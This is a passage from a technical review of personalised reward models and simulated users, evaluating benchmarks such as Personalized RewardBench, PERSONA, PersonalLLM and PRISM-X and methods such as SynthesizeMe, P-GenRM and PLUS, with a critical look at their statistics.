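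*Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) still uses LaMP-QA for both training and testing, and measures success with the rubrics.

### How Ma and colleagues turned the rubrics into pairs

Ma and colleagues took the 2,830 test questions from LaMP-QA and had Gemini-3-Flash, a newer Google model, write two answers of up to 100 words to each. Both prompts contained the question, relevant earlier posts by the same user, and the rubric. The prompt for the chosen answer listed the rubric's points as ones to cover, and the prompt for the rejected answer listed them as ones to avoid.

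Five annotators divided the pairs among themselves and scored every answer from 1 to 5. If an annotator was dissatisfied with an answer, the researchers used the annotator's comments to generate it again. They did this for 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. The table gives the average scores across the three subject areas.

| Quality | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
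| Factual accuracy | 4.97 | 4.65 |
| Relevance | 4.98 | 4.55 |
| Helpfulness | 4.94 | 4.41 |
| Fit with the rubric | 4.89 | 1.46 |

The chosen answers score higher than the rejected ones on all three general qualities in every subject area, although the largest difference by far is in how well they fit the rubric. Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two answers are equally good in general and differ only in how well they suit the user.

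Even a half-point gap in helpfulness could matter, because accuracy depends only on which answer in a pair is better. If the annotators gave only 4s and 5s for helpfulness, and the scores within a pair were unrelated, about 94% of the chosen answers and 41% of the rejected ones would need a 5 to match the averages. A model that always picked the more helpful answer, and guessed on ties, would then be right about 76% of the time. The true figure would be lower if most rejected answers had 5s and a few had very low scores. The annotators may also have given answers lower helpfulness scores for missing the rubric, in which case the gap partly reflects the user's needs.

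### Why models that never see the user beat chance

In the main tests, Ma and colleagues gave the reward models only the question and the answers. They left out the user's earlier posts because ordinary reward models aren't trained to use them, and adding the raw posts lowered accuracy. Even without the posts, Gemini-3-Flash averaged about 75% overall and reached 75.94% on lifestyle questions, the best result in any subject area. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 71% and GPT-5.1 about 68%. It is unclear whether Gemini-3-Flash benefited from having written the answers, since it wrote both answers in every pair.

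Ma and colleagues explain that personal rubrics overlap with what most people want. Their example is a question titled "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?", which they took from the start of one subject area to avoid picking a favourable case. The rubric includes communication with the supervisor. The chosen answer recommends talking openly with her about changing direction, while the rejected answer recommends changing the research topic and never mentions telling her.

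A reader can tell which answer is better without knowing anything about the user, because the rejected one doesn't answer the question. It fails to do so because it was written under an instruction to avoid the points on the rubric, and one of those points was the subject of the question. Other points on the rubric, such as comparing the proposed methods, are impossible to guess from the title.

When the researchers gave Gemini-3-Flash the rubrics and asked it to choose again, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. They argue that the labels are therefore clear, and that the remaining gap of more than 20 points represents personal preferences that ordinary reward models miss. The result shows that the labels match the rubrics, but not how much of the gap a model could close with information about the user, because the rubrics come from the hidden text of the current post. If the user's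 earlier posts don't mention the two research methods, no model could tell from those posts that she wanted to compare them. Adding the raw earlier posts lowered accuracy. A planner that infers a rubric from those posts recovered the loss and often improved on the version with no profile, but the highest accuracy achievable from a user's history remains unknown.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether models could tell the answers apart by style. They trained simple classifiers on features such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of words like "the" and "of". The classifiers were 61% to 65% accurate, which the researchers take as evidence that style is not enough to solve the benchmark. That accuracy is still well above chance and similar to some of the reward models' scores. However, the classifiers learned from other pairs in the benchmark, so an ordinary reward model would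 probably benefit less from the same clues.

In a second test, Ma and colleagues had another language model paraphrase every answer. The accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than 2.1 percentage points, which suggests that the models were responding to content more than wording. The evidence would be stronger if accuracy on the original answers matched the main results. One model scored 62.0% on those answers in this test but averaged 68.5% in the main one, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

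### Whether a high score predicts better answers

Ma and colleagues say that their benchmark reliably predicts how well a reward model will work in practice, which would let developers choose a reward model without trying each one. To test this, they used six reward models to improve the answers of a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the best-of-N test, each reward model picked one of 16 answers. In the reinforcement learning test, it supplied the rewards for training. A larger language model then graded the answers against the users' rubrics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

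| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best-of-16 score (rank) | Reinforcement learning score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 (1) | 0.333 (1) |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 (5) | 0.142 (4) |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 (3) | 0.165 (3) |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 (4) | 0.093 (5) |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 (6) | 0.077 (6) |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 (2) | 0.329 (2) |

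The most accurate model came first in both tests, but the least accurate came second. The rank correlation between accuracy and results, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With only six models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Random rankings would give a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time, and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

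Leaving out one model, InternLM2 1.8B, raises the correlations substantially, to 0.7 and 0.9, but five models are too few to rule out chance. The benchmark may be a good predictor, but testing that would require many more reward models.

Ma and colleagues put more weight on measures that depend most on getting the top of the ranking right. On one of these, NDCG, their benchmark scores 0.92 for best-of-N and 0.93 for reinforcement learning, where 1 is perfect. With six models, though, any ranking that puts the right model first scores about 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. The high scores therefore mostly reflect picking the right model for first place, which a random guess would do one time in six.

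Ma and colleagues respond to doubts about the small sample by noting that they measured each model's accuracy on roughly 770 to 1,070 pairs per subject area, which gives a margin of error of about three points. The individual accuracies are therefore fairly reliable, but the correlation still rests on six models. The margin is also too wide to separate Skywork 1B from Skywork 3B.

The reinforcement learning results are also harder to interpret because the researchers removed the usual penalty for drifting away from the original language model, which leaves training free to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Training with two of the six reward models produced language models that scored lower than the untrained one, which averaged 0.136. The ranking may partly reflect how well each reward model withstands training without the penalty, which matters less to a developer who keeps it.

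Ma and colleagues also compared their benchmark with PersonalRewardBench, whose labels are real users' choices. Scores on its two halves had correlations of 0.03 to 0.14 with the same results. But this comparison favours Personalized RewardBench, because rubrics determine both its labels and the grades for the final answers. A reward model that predicted users' choices perfectly could still do badly on both the labels and the grades if people often prefer an answer that covers fewer of the rubric's points.

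The researchers defend the grading on the grounds that the grading model and their annotators favoured the same answer in 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. But the annotators were also scoring how well each answer fitted the rubric, and one answer in each pair had been written to avoid fitting it. In the LaMP-QA test, where neither answer was deliberately bad, the same grading model agreed with human raters only 73% of the time. A best-of-N test is closer to the LaMP-QA case, since the reward model has to choose between 16 answers that all come from one language model trying to answer the question.

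## Simulated users in place of human annotators

Human annotators are slow and expensive, and a researcher who changes a model has to pay them again to judge its new answers. A simulated user can judge any number of answers at any time. It is either a language model playing a person from a description or a formula that scores answers.

### Asking a language model to play a persona

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) created 1,586 personas that roughly match the US population. They started with records from a US census survey, had GPT-4 remove the roughly 8.5% of profiles with contradictory details, and then added personality scores, values and habits. One persona is a 73-year-old retired manager and Democrat, born in the Philippines, who loves gardening and scores low on agreeableness. Another is a ten-year-old who prefers to express herself through drawing.

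Castricato and colleagues took 3,868 questions from PRISM that GPT-4 had classed as controversial and paired them with personas at random, so the persona is unrelated to the topic. This avoids a problem in PRISM, where it is hard to separate what people like from what they ask about. However, random pairing could also match personas with questions they would be unlikely to ask, such as a ten-year-old persona with a question about tax policy.

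They made each preference pair in three steps:

1. GPT-4 answered the prompt without seeing the persona.
2. GPT-4 read the persona and criticised the answer from that person's point of view.
3. GPT-4 rewrote the answer to suit the persona, without openly mentioning any personal details.

The researchers labelled the rewrite as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one, assuming that the persona would prefer the rewrite. The dataset has 317,200 pairs, 200 per persona, split evenly between training and testing. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to play the persona and choose, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time, but GPT-4 had also written the rewrite to please that persona.

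For every persona, the researchers also told GPT-4 that the person "prefers short answers" and that the rewrite had to be shorter than the original. If GPT-4 usually followed these instructions, a reward model could score well by always choosing the shorter answer, without using the persona.

To check the role-play, Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people, assigned each one of 20 personas, and asked them to choose between answers to ten questions. GPT-4's agreement with them, measured by kappa, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. But the researchers told participants to choose what the persona would like rather than what they liked themselves, and warned them that the person described might not exist. As with PersonaFeedback, the result shows only that GPT-4 interprets a description much as people do.

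In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 peer-reviewed persona studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that the studies often didn't properly specify the task or the population of interest.

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) used the PERSONA method to fill gaps in human data. They needed many people to judge the same answers, which PRISM does not provide, so they added simulated judgements until each prompt had 50. On this data, a language model judge chose their personalised answers over ordinary ones 76.7% of the time after the system had seen five of a user's choices, and 80.2% after ten. In a separate test, 28 volunteers preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's 67% of the time. The two tests used different prompts and models, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the simulation's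 error.

### Building a user from reward models

*PersonalLLM* simulates each user by weighting the scores of ten existing reward models, without role-play. Its dataset contains 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight answers from leading models of 2024 such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. All eight answers were meant to be good enough for people to disagree about which was best.

Mixing reward models can produce preferences that none of them has alone. Suppose that two reward models score three answers:

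| Who scores the answers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Reward model 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| User with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| User with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| User with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The user with equal weights prefers C, although neither reward model ranks it first. Any user who gives the first model a weight between one third and two thirds also prefers C.

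The number of users in that range depends on how the weights are distributed. PersonalLLM draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a total of 1 into random shares, where α controls how even the shares are. In the two-model example, a third of users would prefer C if every split were equally likely (α = 1). At α = 0.05, the value in the PersonalLLM experiments, only about 3% would. With ten reward models and α still at 0.05, a user's largest weight averages at least 0.7. A typical PersonalLLM user's preferences therefore mostly follow one existing reward model, with small adjustments from the others.

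The researchers compared 1,000 of these users with 500 personas. For each persona, they gave the same reward model the persona's description and had it score the answers.

| Share of prompts where... | Weighted users | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is the favourite of a majority | About 50% | About 90% |
| At least five of the eight answers are somebody's favourite | About 60% | About 30% |

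They conclude that persona prompting produces preferences half as diverse as those of the weighted users. However, there were twice as many weighted users, so an unusual favourite was more likely to appear among them. A chat model might also have played the personas with more variety than a reward model did. The researchers also control how diverse the weighted users are by setting α, and a higher value makes them more alike. They did not ask people to choose between the same eight answers, so it is unclear which group is closer to real users' preferences.

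OpinionQA, a set of US survey questions, scores how closely the distribution of simulated opinions matches that of real people, with 1 for a perfect match. The weighted simulated users scored 0.839, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. But that study's results cast doubt on the measure. Ada, one of OpenAI's weakest models at the time, scored about 0.8 for most demographic groups, while the far more capable text-davinci-003 scored about 0.7. A model may therefore score well just by giving varied answers. The score also compares whole populations, so it would stay the same if the simulated users swapped opinions with one another.

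PersonalLLM is meant as a cheap way to develop algorithms that learn a user's tastes from a few choices. The researchers hope that progress with its simulated users will carry over to real ones, though they do not claim that the simulated users closely resemble people.

### How well a language model predicts a real person's choice

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) ran an early test of how well LLM role-play matches real people's answers. They gave GPT-4 a person's profile and two options, and asked which one that person had chosen or written.

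| Dataset | What GPT-4 had to predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Text that matches the person's attributes | 94.6% |
| PRISM | The AI answer that the person preferred | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | The person's answer to a survey question | 63.5% |
| Empathic Conversations | The person's response to a distressing news story | 59.1% |

The Reddit task is easy because one option openly reflects facts in the profile. Dong, Hu and Collier attribute much of the difficulty elsewhere to sparse profiles, which leave out the information relevant to the question. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor does little to help predict their favourite drink.

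They tested this by removing everything from the profile except the person's religion. On OpinionQA, overall accuracy fell from 63% to 59%. On PRISM, it stayed at 73%, so the rest of the profile had not improved accuracy. The researchers explain that one of the two PRISM answers is often clearly better, whoever is asking. GPT-4's score on PRISM is therefore poor evidence that it can simulate a particular person.

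Dong, Hu and Collier also asked GPT-4 to state its certainty from 1 to 100, and treated scores of 80 or more as high. On PRISM, GPT-4 was right in 90.8% of the 120 high-certainty cases and 70.3% of the other 871. On OpinionQA, the figures were 80.4% of 480 cases and 60.2% of 2,535. Keeping only the high-certainty labels would discard more than 80% of the data.

The remaining cases may not reveal personal taste. When GPT-4 knew only a person's religion, it reported high certainty in 92 PRISM cases and was right in 88% of them, probably because it had found an answer that almost anyone would prefer. Stated certainty depended more on the profile in OpinionQA, where the number of high-certainty cases fell from 480 to 10 when the profile shrank.

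When three human annotators were given the same information as GPT-4, their majority vote matched the real person's answer on 63.3% of 300 OpinionQA questions, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. Replacing annotators with a language model may therefore reduce accuracy little when both have only a profile to go on, but both are much less accurate than asking the user.

### Real participants and their simulated counterparts

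In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had people from the original PRISM study talk to four AI models and rank them. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's profile from the PRISM survey.

The researchers ran two main versions. In Sim-Judgement, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations with the four models and ranked the models. In Sim-Dynamic, GPT-4o received the same general instruction as the participant, such as to discuss something controversial, and held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. The comparison covers 1,855 rankings by 497 people.

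Kirk and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If a person ranks the four models W, X, Y, Z and GPT-4o ranks them X, W, Y, Z, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, and random ones average 0.

The researchers used participants' self-consistency as a ceiling. Each participant had both ranked the four models and rated them on a scale, so the researchers turned the ratings into a second ranking and measured how well it agreed with the first.

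| Measure | Sim-Judgement | Sim-Dynamic | Human self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's overall preferences | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Average Kendall's tau | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Same favourite (25% by chance) | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

A tau of 0.22 means that GPT-4o ordered about 61% of pairs the same way as the participant, and a tau of 0.11 means about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. The human ceiling may be somewhat too high, because participants gave their rankings and ratings in the same session, about the same conversations.

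The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 are high, but each is calculated across only four AI models. Sim-Judgement also reversed the order of the top two models. People slightly favoured the one trained on individual users' preferences over the one trained on pooled preferences, so a researcher relying on Sim-Judgement would have concluded that personalised training was slightly worse.

In a third version, the researchers gave GPT-4o the participant's real opening message. It still identified the favourite only about 32% of the time, so the choice of topics does not fully explain Sim-Dynamic's low accuracy.

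### Why averages can be right when individuals are wrong

Suppose that 32 people out of 100 prefer one model, 28 a second, 22 a third and 18 a fourth, roughly the split in PRISM-X participants' choices after the first answer. A simulator that randomly assigned these 100 favourites to the 100 people would match the totals exactly, but the expected share of people assigned their own favourite would be only 0.32² + 0.28² + 0.22² + 0.18², or 26%. Naming the most popular model for everyone would be right 32% of the time, about as often as Sim-Dynamic was.

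Averages also hide errors that cancel out. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order in which the models appeared, so each position should have held the favourite about 25% of the time. In people's rankings, the share ranged from 23% to 29%. Sim-Judgement ranked the model shown first as best in 33.8% of cases and the model shown last in 15.0%. For Sim-Dynamic, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%, although the researchers had told GPT-4o not to let the order influence its ranking. Every model had the same chance of appearing first, so this bias gave none of them an advantage on average. But it often produced the wrong result for a participant whose favourite appeared last.

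People and simulators were also both more likely to favour models that gave longer, more specific or more sycophantic answers. Because of these shared preferences, a simulator can rank the models roughly correctly without any information about the individual.

A developer who wants a rough idea of which assistant people will like may therefore find simulated users good enough. They are much less suitable for training or testing a personalised reward model, because each wrong label assigns a false preference to a particular user.

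### How simulated users talk

In Sim-Dynamic, a language model supplies the user's side of the conversation as well as the judgements. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits.

| Trait | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, informal writing | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Repeating details from the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Flattering or readily agreeing with the AI | 1.18 | 3.41 |
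| Treating the AI as a companion | 2.22 | 4.43 |

Real people often typed short fragments with mistakes, while simulated users wrote polished sentences and repeated details from their profiles. For example, a simulated teacher might begin, "As a teacher who values honesty, I'd like your view on remote work," whereas a real teacher would just ask the question.

The simulated users also covered a narrower range of topics. They favoured familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income and work–life balance. Only real people raised certain sensitive subjects, including abortion and Israel–Palestine, and news from after GPT-4o's training. The simulated users resembled one another much more than real people did, especially when they talked about their emotional wellbeing.

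These differences made the AI models' answers more opinionated, specific and sycophantic in simulated conversations than in real ones. When a user became more flattering, the AI's next message tended to be more flattering if the user was real and less flattering if the user was simulated. A dataset built from such conversations would therefore contain unrealistic prompts and answers, even if someone later labelled every pair correctly.

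### Newer simulators

Kirk and colleagues stress that they tested a common but fairly simple method, and that more advanced simulators, such as HumanLM, might do better. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) built HumanLM by training a small language model to work out a person's likely beliefs, goals and emotions before writing a reply on their behalf. Another language model then scored how well the reply matched what the person had written.

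HumanLM beat the best alternative on each type of text by an average of 16.3%, but its average score was only 13.2%. On messages to AI assistants, it scored 6.1%, against 5.8% for the next best method. People judged it more favourably in a live test, where 111 participants replied to a Reddit post and then read simulated versions of their replies. About 56% rated HumanLM's version as mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, against 45% for the best alternative. Predicting what someone will write is also a different task from predicting which answer they will prefer.

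Other tests from 2026 found problems similar to those in PRISM-X. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who used AI agents to complete tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and gave more positive feedback than the people did. Higher ratings alone would not distort preference pairs, but a simulator that rates everything highly shows little difference between responses for a reward model to learn from. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that simulated users in the same test cannot decide to abandon their goal, whereas real customers can.

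*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) groups similar behaviours and checks whether each group is equally common among real and simulated users. This could reveal the lack of variety that Kirk and colleagues found. But like the OpinionQA score, it cannot show whether a simulated user matches the particular person it is meant to represent.

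Giving a language model more information about a user does not always enable it to predict what they like. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four language models as judges of a personalised research assistant. The judges had to predict whether a user had liked or disliked part of the assistant's output. They were given the same material the users saw, including research papers, plus six worked examples, but did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

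*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had more success using people's past judgements instead of a description. It simulated 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of answers and could also state no preference. For each annotator, a language model predicted new judgements from up to eight earlier ones, sometimes with the annotator's spoken explanations. The best version was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than the same kind of judge with no information about the annotator. The explanations helped most, while records of how annotators had clicked through the task often reduced accuracy.

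The method worked less well for annotators who often disagreed with the consensus, and these are the people with the most to gain from personalisation. It was also laborious, because annotators had to watch replays of their own sessions and explain their choices aloud.

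## Reward models that read a description of the user

A personalised reward model computes r(u, x, y), and the simplest way to supply the user u is as text. Because language models take text as input, an engineer can put a description of the user before the question without otherwise changing the model. The model then either returns a number, as an ordinary reward model does, or acts as a judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring the answers. The designs differ mainly in where the description comes from and what the model learns from.

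### Answers written with and without a persona

The easiest training data to produce comes from Tao and colleagues, who made 10,000 preference pairs to go with PersonaFeedback. GPT-4o-mini answered each question once with a persona's profile and once without it, and the researchers labelled the answer written with the profile as chosen. They added 3,632 pairs in which the chosen answer was clearly more helpful, taken from HelpSteer2, a dataset about general answer quality. They then trained small reward models on the mixture with the Bradley-Terry loss.

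Training on HelpSteer2 and persona pairs raised the PersonaFeedback accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, from 50.4% to 69.6%. Training on HelpSteer2 alone left it at 49.8%, so the gain came from the persona pairs. However, the model reached only about 57% on the hard tier. Two larger models showed the same pattern. The table shows how many percentage points adding the persona pairs to HelpSteer2 raised each model's accuracy on the persona-specific questions.

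| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +52.3 | +6.7 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +29.1 | +6.9 | +2.1 |
| Gemma 2B | +16.8 | +7.3 | +3.7 |

After training on HelpSteer2 alone, the smallest model was right only 33.6% of the time on the easy tier, which is especially odd because it means the model usually preferred the answer that the annotators had rejected. Training on the persona pairs raised its accuracy to 85.9%.

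The likely reason is that the easy test cases resemble the training pairs. In both, one answer usually contains personal details and the other often doesn't. A model can do well by giving a higher score to any answer with personal details, whether or not they fit the persona. If the persona drinks cold brew, such a model would score an answer that mentions green tea as highly as one that mentions cold brew. This rule is much less useful in the hard tier, where the two answers are close variants of each other.

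A developer could test whether a reward model has only learned to recognise personal detail by having it compare an answer written for the given persona with one written for a different persona. A model with this problem would score about 50%. Training on these pairs as well would force the model to use the persona.

### Raw history and inferred rubrics

Most users have no written persona, but a system may hold their past messages. On Personalized RewardBench, Ma and colleagues found that raw posts lowered accuracy and that rubrics inferred by a planner gave better results. One difficulty is that the posts are about other subjects, so the reward model has to infer what an old post about a family argument, for example, implies for a question about a PhD.

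The planner writes the rubric first, so the reward model reads only the question, the rubric and the answers. The planner learned to do this by predicting the known rubrics for about 24,000 questions in LaMP-QA's training set, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

As with LaMP-QA, some of the benefit may come from the planner learning what rubrics usually contain. A planner given only the question, or given another user's posts, would be a good comparison.

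Ma and colleagues also trained reward models with a short persona summary as part of the input, on data from Chatbot Arena. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, adding the summary raised accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject area. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, it did so in only five. For a plain Bradley-Terry model, the summary raised the 8B version's accuracy by about two points and lowered the 3B version's by about two points. Without the summary, the 3B version was 11 points more accurate than the 8B version, so the choice of base model affected accuracy far more than the summary did.

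### From three choices to a persona

SynthesizeMe, the method that Ryan and colleagues developed alongside PersonalRewardBench, writes a persona from a user's past choices. Suppose an invented user, Ruth, has made three:

| Ruth's question | Answer she chose | Answer she rejected |
|---|---|---|
| How do I get red wine out of a carpet? | Four short steps | The same steps with the chemistry of stains |
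| Should I fix my mortgage rate? | A comparison of costs, with figures | "Yes, if you want certainty" |
| Why didn't my bread rise? | The most likely cause | Eight possible causes |

The method has three steps:

1. A language model reads a question and both answers, knowing nothing about Ruth, and reasons about which answer she might prefer. If it picks the wrong one, the method discards that reasoning. It does this ten times with random subsets of her choices, and keeps the set of reasoning that best predicts some other choices of hers, which the method has held back for validation.
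2. The language model turns the surviving reasoning into a written persona.
3. The model goes through her choices again with the persona in front of it. After another ten attempts, the method keeps the past choices that work best as examples, again judged by the held-back choices.

The resulting prompt contains the persona and the examples. Any language model can use it to act as a judge without further training.

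Suppose the model guesses correctly about the carpet and the bread but wrongly about the mortgage. The persona might then be: "Ruth is practical and busy. She likes short, direct answers with one clear recommendation." Ruth asks whether to lease or buy her next car. Answer A takes two sentences to recommend buying, and answer B compares the costs over six years. A reward model that reads this persona might score A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, which gives a 73% chance that Ruth prefers A.

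Ruth's mortgage choice suggests the opposite. The first step dropped it because the model could not predict it without information about her, but the choices that are hardest to predict may best distinguish her from other people. Repeated attempts might keep the choice from being dropped, since the model could sometimes predict it correctly. The third step might also restore it as an example, and a judge that saw it could well choose B.

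The held-back choices are meant to screen out bad personas, but most users have so few that a persona can easily pass by luck. The median Chatbot Arena user in the benchmark has only one or two. If each prediction were a coin toss, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would get two held-back choices right would be 94%. For the median PRISM user, who has about four held-back choices, the chance of getting them all right would still be 48%.

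### How much the persona helps

Ryan and colleagues tested the persona and the examples separately. The table shows the accuracy of two Llama models as judges on PersonalRewardBench.

| What the judge reads about the user | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
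| Examples | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |

For the 70B model, all of the gain came from the examples. The persona alone did slightly worse than no information, and adding it to the examples didn't help. The persona was more useful to the 8B model on Chatbot Arena, especially after the researchers used the 70B model to improve the instructions for writing it. With that persona and the examples, the 8B model reached 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and 55.2% on PRISM. The Chatbot Arena figures have margins of error of about four points, so the smaller differences between them could be due to chance. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the examples contain subtle preferences that the personas leave out.

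GPT-4o-mini also judged whether each persona was a strong match for what a PRISM participant had said they wanted from an AI. Personas written by the 70B model matched their own user's statement 56.1% of the time and a random user's about 46% of the time. The difference is statistically significant, but most of the apparent matches would also have occurred with a random user's statement.

One reason may be that many personas describe what almost everyone wants, so they do little to distinguish one user from another. When the researchers grouped the Chatbot Arena personas by theme, the largest groups included "Analytical Depth", "Structured Information" and "Accuracy and Precision". Only eight personas fell under "Humor and Playfulness".

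Even so, the 70B judge predicted PRISM participants' preferences more accurately from examples of their past choices (57.8%) than from demographic details such as age and religion (53.9%). SynthesizeMe also improved accuracy in 12 of 14 tests on models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The two exceptions were Gemini 2.5 models on Chatbot Arena, and Ryan and colleagues suggest these models may already have been trained on that public data.

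The pooled reward model was still much more accurate than these judges. Training it to read SynthesizeMe's personas changed its accuracy by about one point at most, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. A short persona seems to add little for a model that has already learned the preferences of the wider population.

### Criteria written for each question

A user may want a short answer when asking about cleaning a carpet and figures when asking about borrowing money, so no single adjective describes their preferences. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the reward model write a new persona and a new set of criteria for every question. The model reads the question, the two candidate answers and some of the user's past choices. It gives each criterion a weight, scores both answers on it and adds up the weighted scores.

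For the car question, the model might give "figures for money decisions" a weight of 0.6 and "brevity" a weight of 0.4. If answer A scores 3 out of 10 for figures and 9 for brevity, its weighted total is 5.4. If answer B scores 9 and 5, its total is 7.4, so B wins, and Ruth could read the criteria to see why.

Training has three stages. First, OpenAI's o3 model writes personas, criteria and scores. The researchers filter these, and the smaller model learns to imitate the ones that remain. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

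R = 0.5 × coverage + 1 × correct.

"Correct" is 1 if the model scores the user's chosen answer higher, and 0 otherwise. "Coverage" is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the criteria reflect preferences that the user stated or that the researchers generated. Badly formatted output gets a penalty of 0.1. The third stage gradually adds harder pairs and drops the coverage term. The stated preferences only guide training, so the finished model can work from past choices alone.

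The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B from Zhang, Lin and colleagues' own tests on PersonalRewardBench. These results differ slightly from those of Ryan and colleagues.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Pooled reward model trained with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
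| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 evaluations | 75.9% | 68.1% |

P-GenRM beats the pooled model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. Both margins are about twice the standard error or a little more. The pooled model gives a score without writing any reasoning and was not trained on output from o3, so some of P-GenRM's advantage could come from those differences rather than from information about the user. The coverage reward had added only about one point on each dataset by the end of the second stage.

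The most accurate version averages 16 evaluations based on the user's own history with eight based on the histories of similar users. Most of the improvement comes from repeating the evaluation, which smooths out random variation. Running 32 evaluations on the user's own history is almost as accurate, at 75.6% and 67.7%.

Given only the histories of similar users, the model's accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, lower than with a single evaluation based on the user's own history. The model is clearly using the text about the user. But that text may not explain the whole lead over the pooled model, because the wrong history can itself do harm. Salemi and Zamani found that a stranger's posts made answers worse than no posts did.

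### Summaries trained to predict choices

SynthesizeMe tries out personas and keeps the ones that seem to work, but it doesn't train the model that writes them. An earlier method, *RLPF* (2024), trained a model to summarise a user's past activities. It rewarded summaries for being short and for allowing a second language model, which stayed fixed, to predict the user's next activity. PLUS, introduced in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025), trains the model that writes the summaries together with the reward model.

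A summariser reads the user's past conversations and writes a summary z. The reward model reads z and scores two answers. If the user chose answer A over answer B, the summariser's reward is

log σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z)),

which is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with the sign reversed. The summariser therefore earns more when its summary helps the reward model predict the choice. The researchers update the summariser, then update the reward model on the new summaries, and keep alternating.

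Suppose that Ruth did choose the detailed answer about the car. With the summary "likes short, direct answers", the reward model put that answer 1 point behind, so the summariser's reward is log σ(−1), or −1.31. With "likes short answers, but wants figures for decisions about money", the detailed answer might be 1 point ahead, which would make the reward log σ(1), or −0.31. Over many such cases, the summariser learns to mention money. The user's past conversations don't need preference labels, but the choices used for training do.

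Nam and colleagues report that PLUS improved accuracy by 11% to 77% over a pooled model. These must be relative increases, because a gain of 77 percentage points would require the pooled model to start at 23% or lower. The datasets also suit the method. In one, half the users prefer to talk about dogs and half about cats, so a pooled model cannot satisfy both groups. In the other two, each user prefers answers that rate higher on certain qualities, such as helpfulness or honesty, and the researchers used only pairs on which users disagreed. One sentence can fully describe any of these users, so the tests give little idea of what a summary would lose about a real person.

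Training the summariser mattered because, without it, summaries often described what the user had talked about instead of what the user liked. Even GPT-4's summaries often missed key details. Giving the reward model the full list of past choices worked less well than giving it a summary from the trained summariser, particularly when the topic changed. Nam and colleagues suggest that the longer input makes learning harder.

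On PRISM, GPT-4o's answers beat its ordinary ones in 72% of comparisons when it had PLUS summaries of the participants. According to the project page, *Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS)*, the judge was a reward model that had read the participants' own statements of what they wanted. No participant judged the answers. Kirk and colleagues found that such statements corresponded only weakly with the reasons people gave for particular choices, so the 72% may be a better measure of what participants say they like than of what they would choose.

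### Personas for the rejected answer

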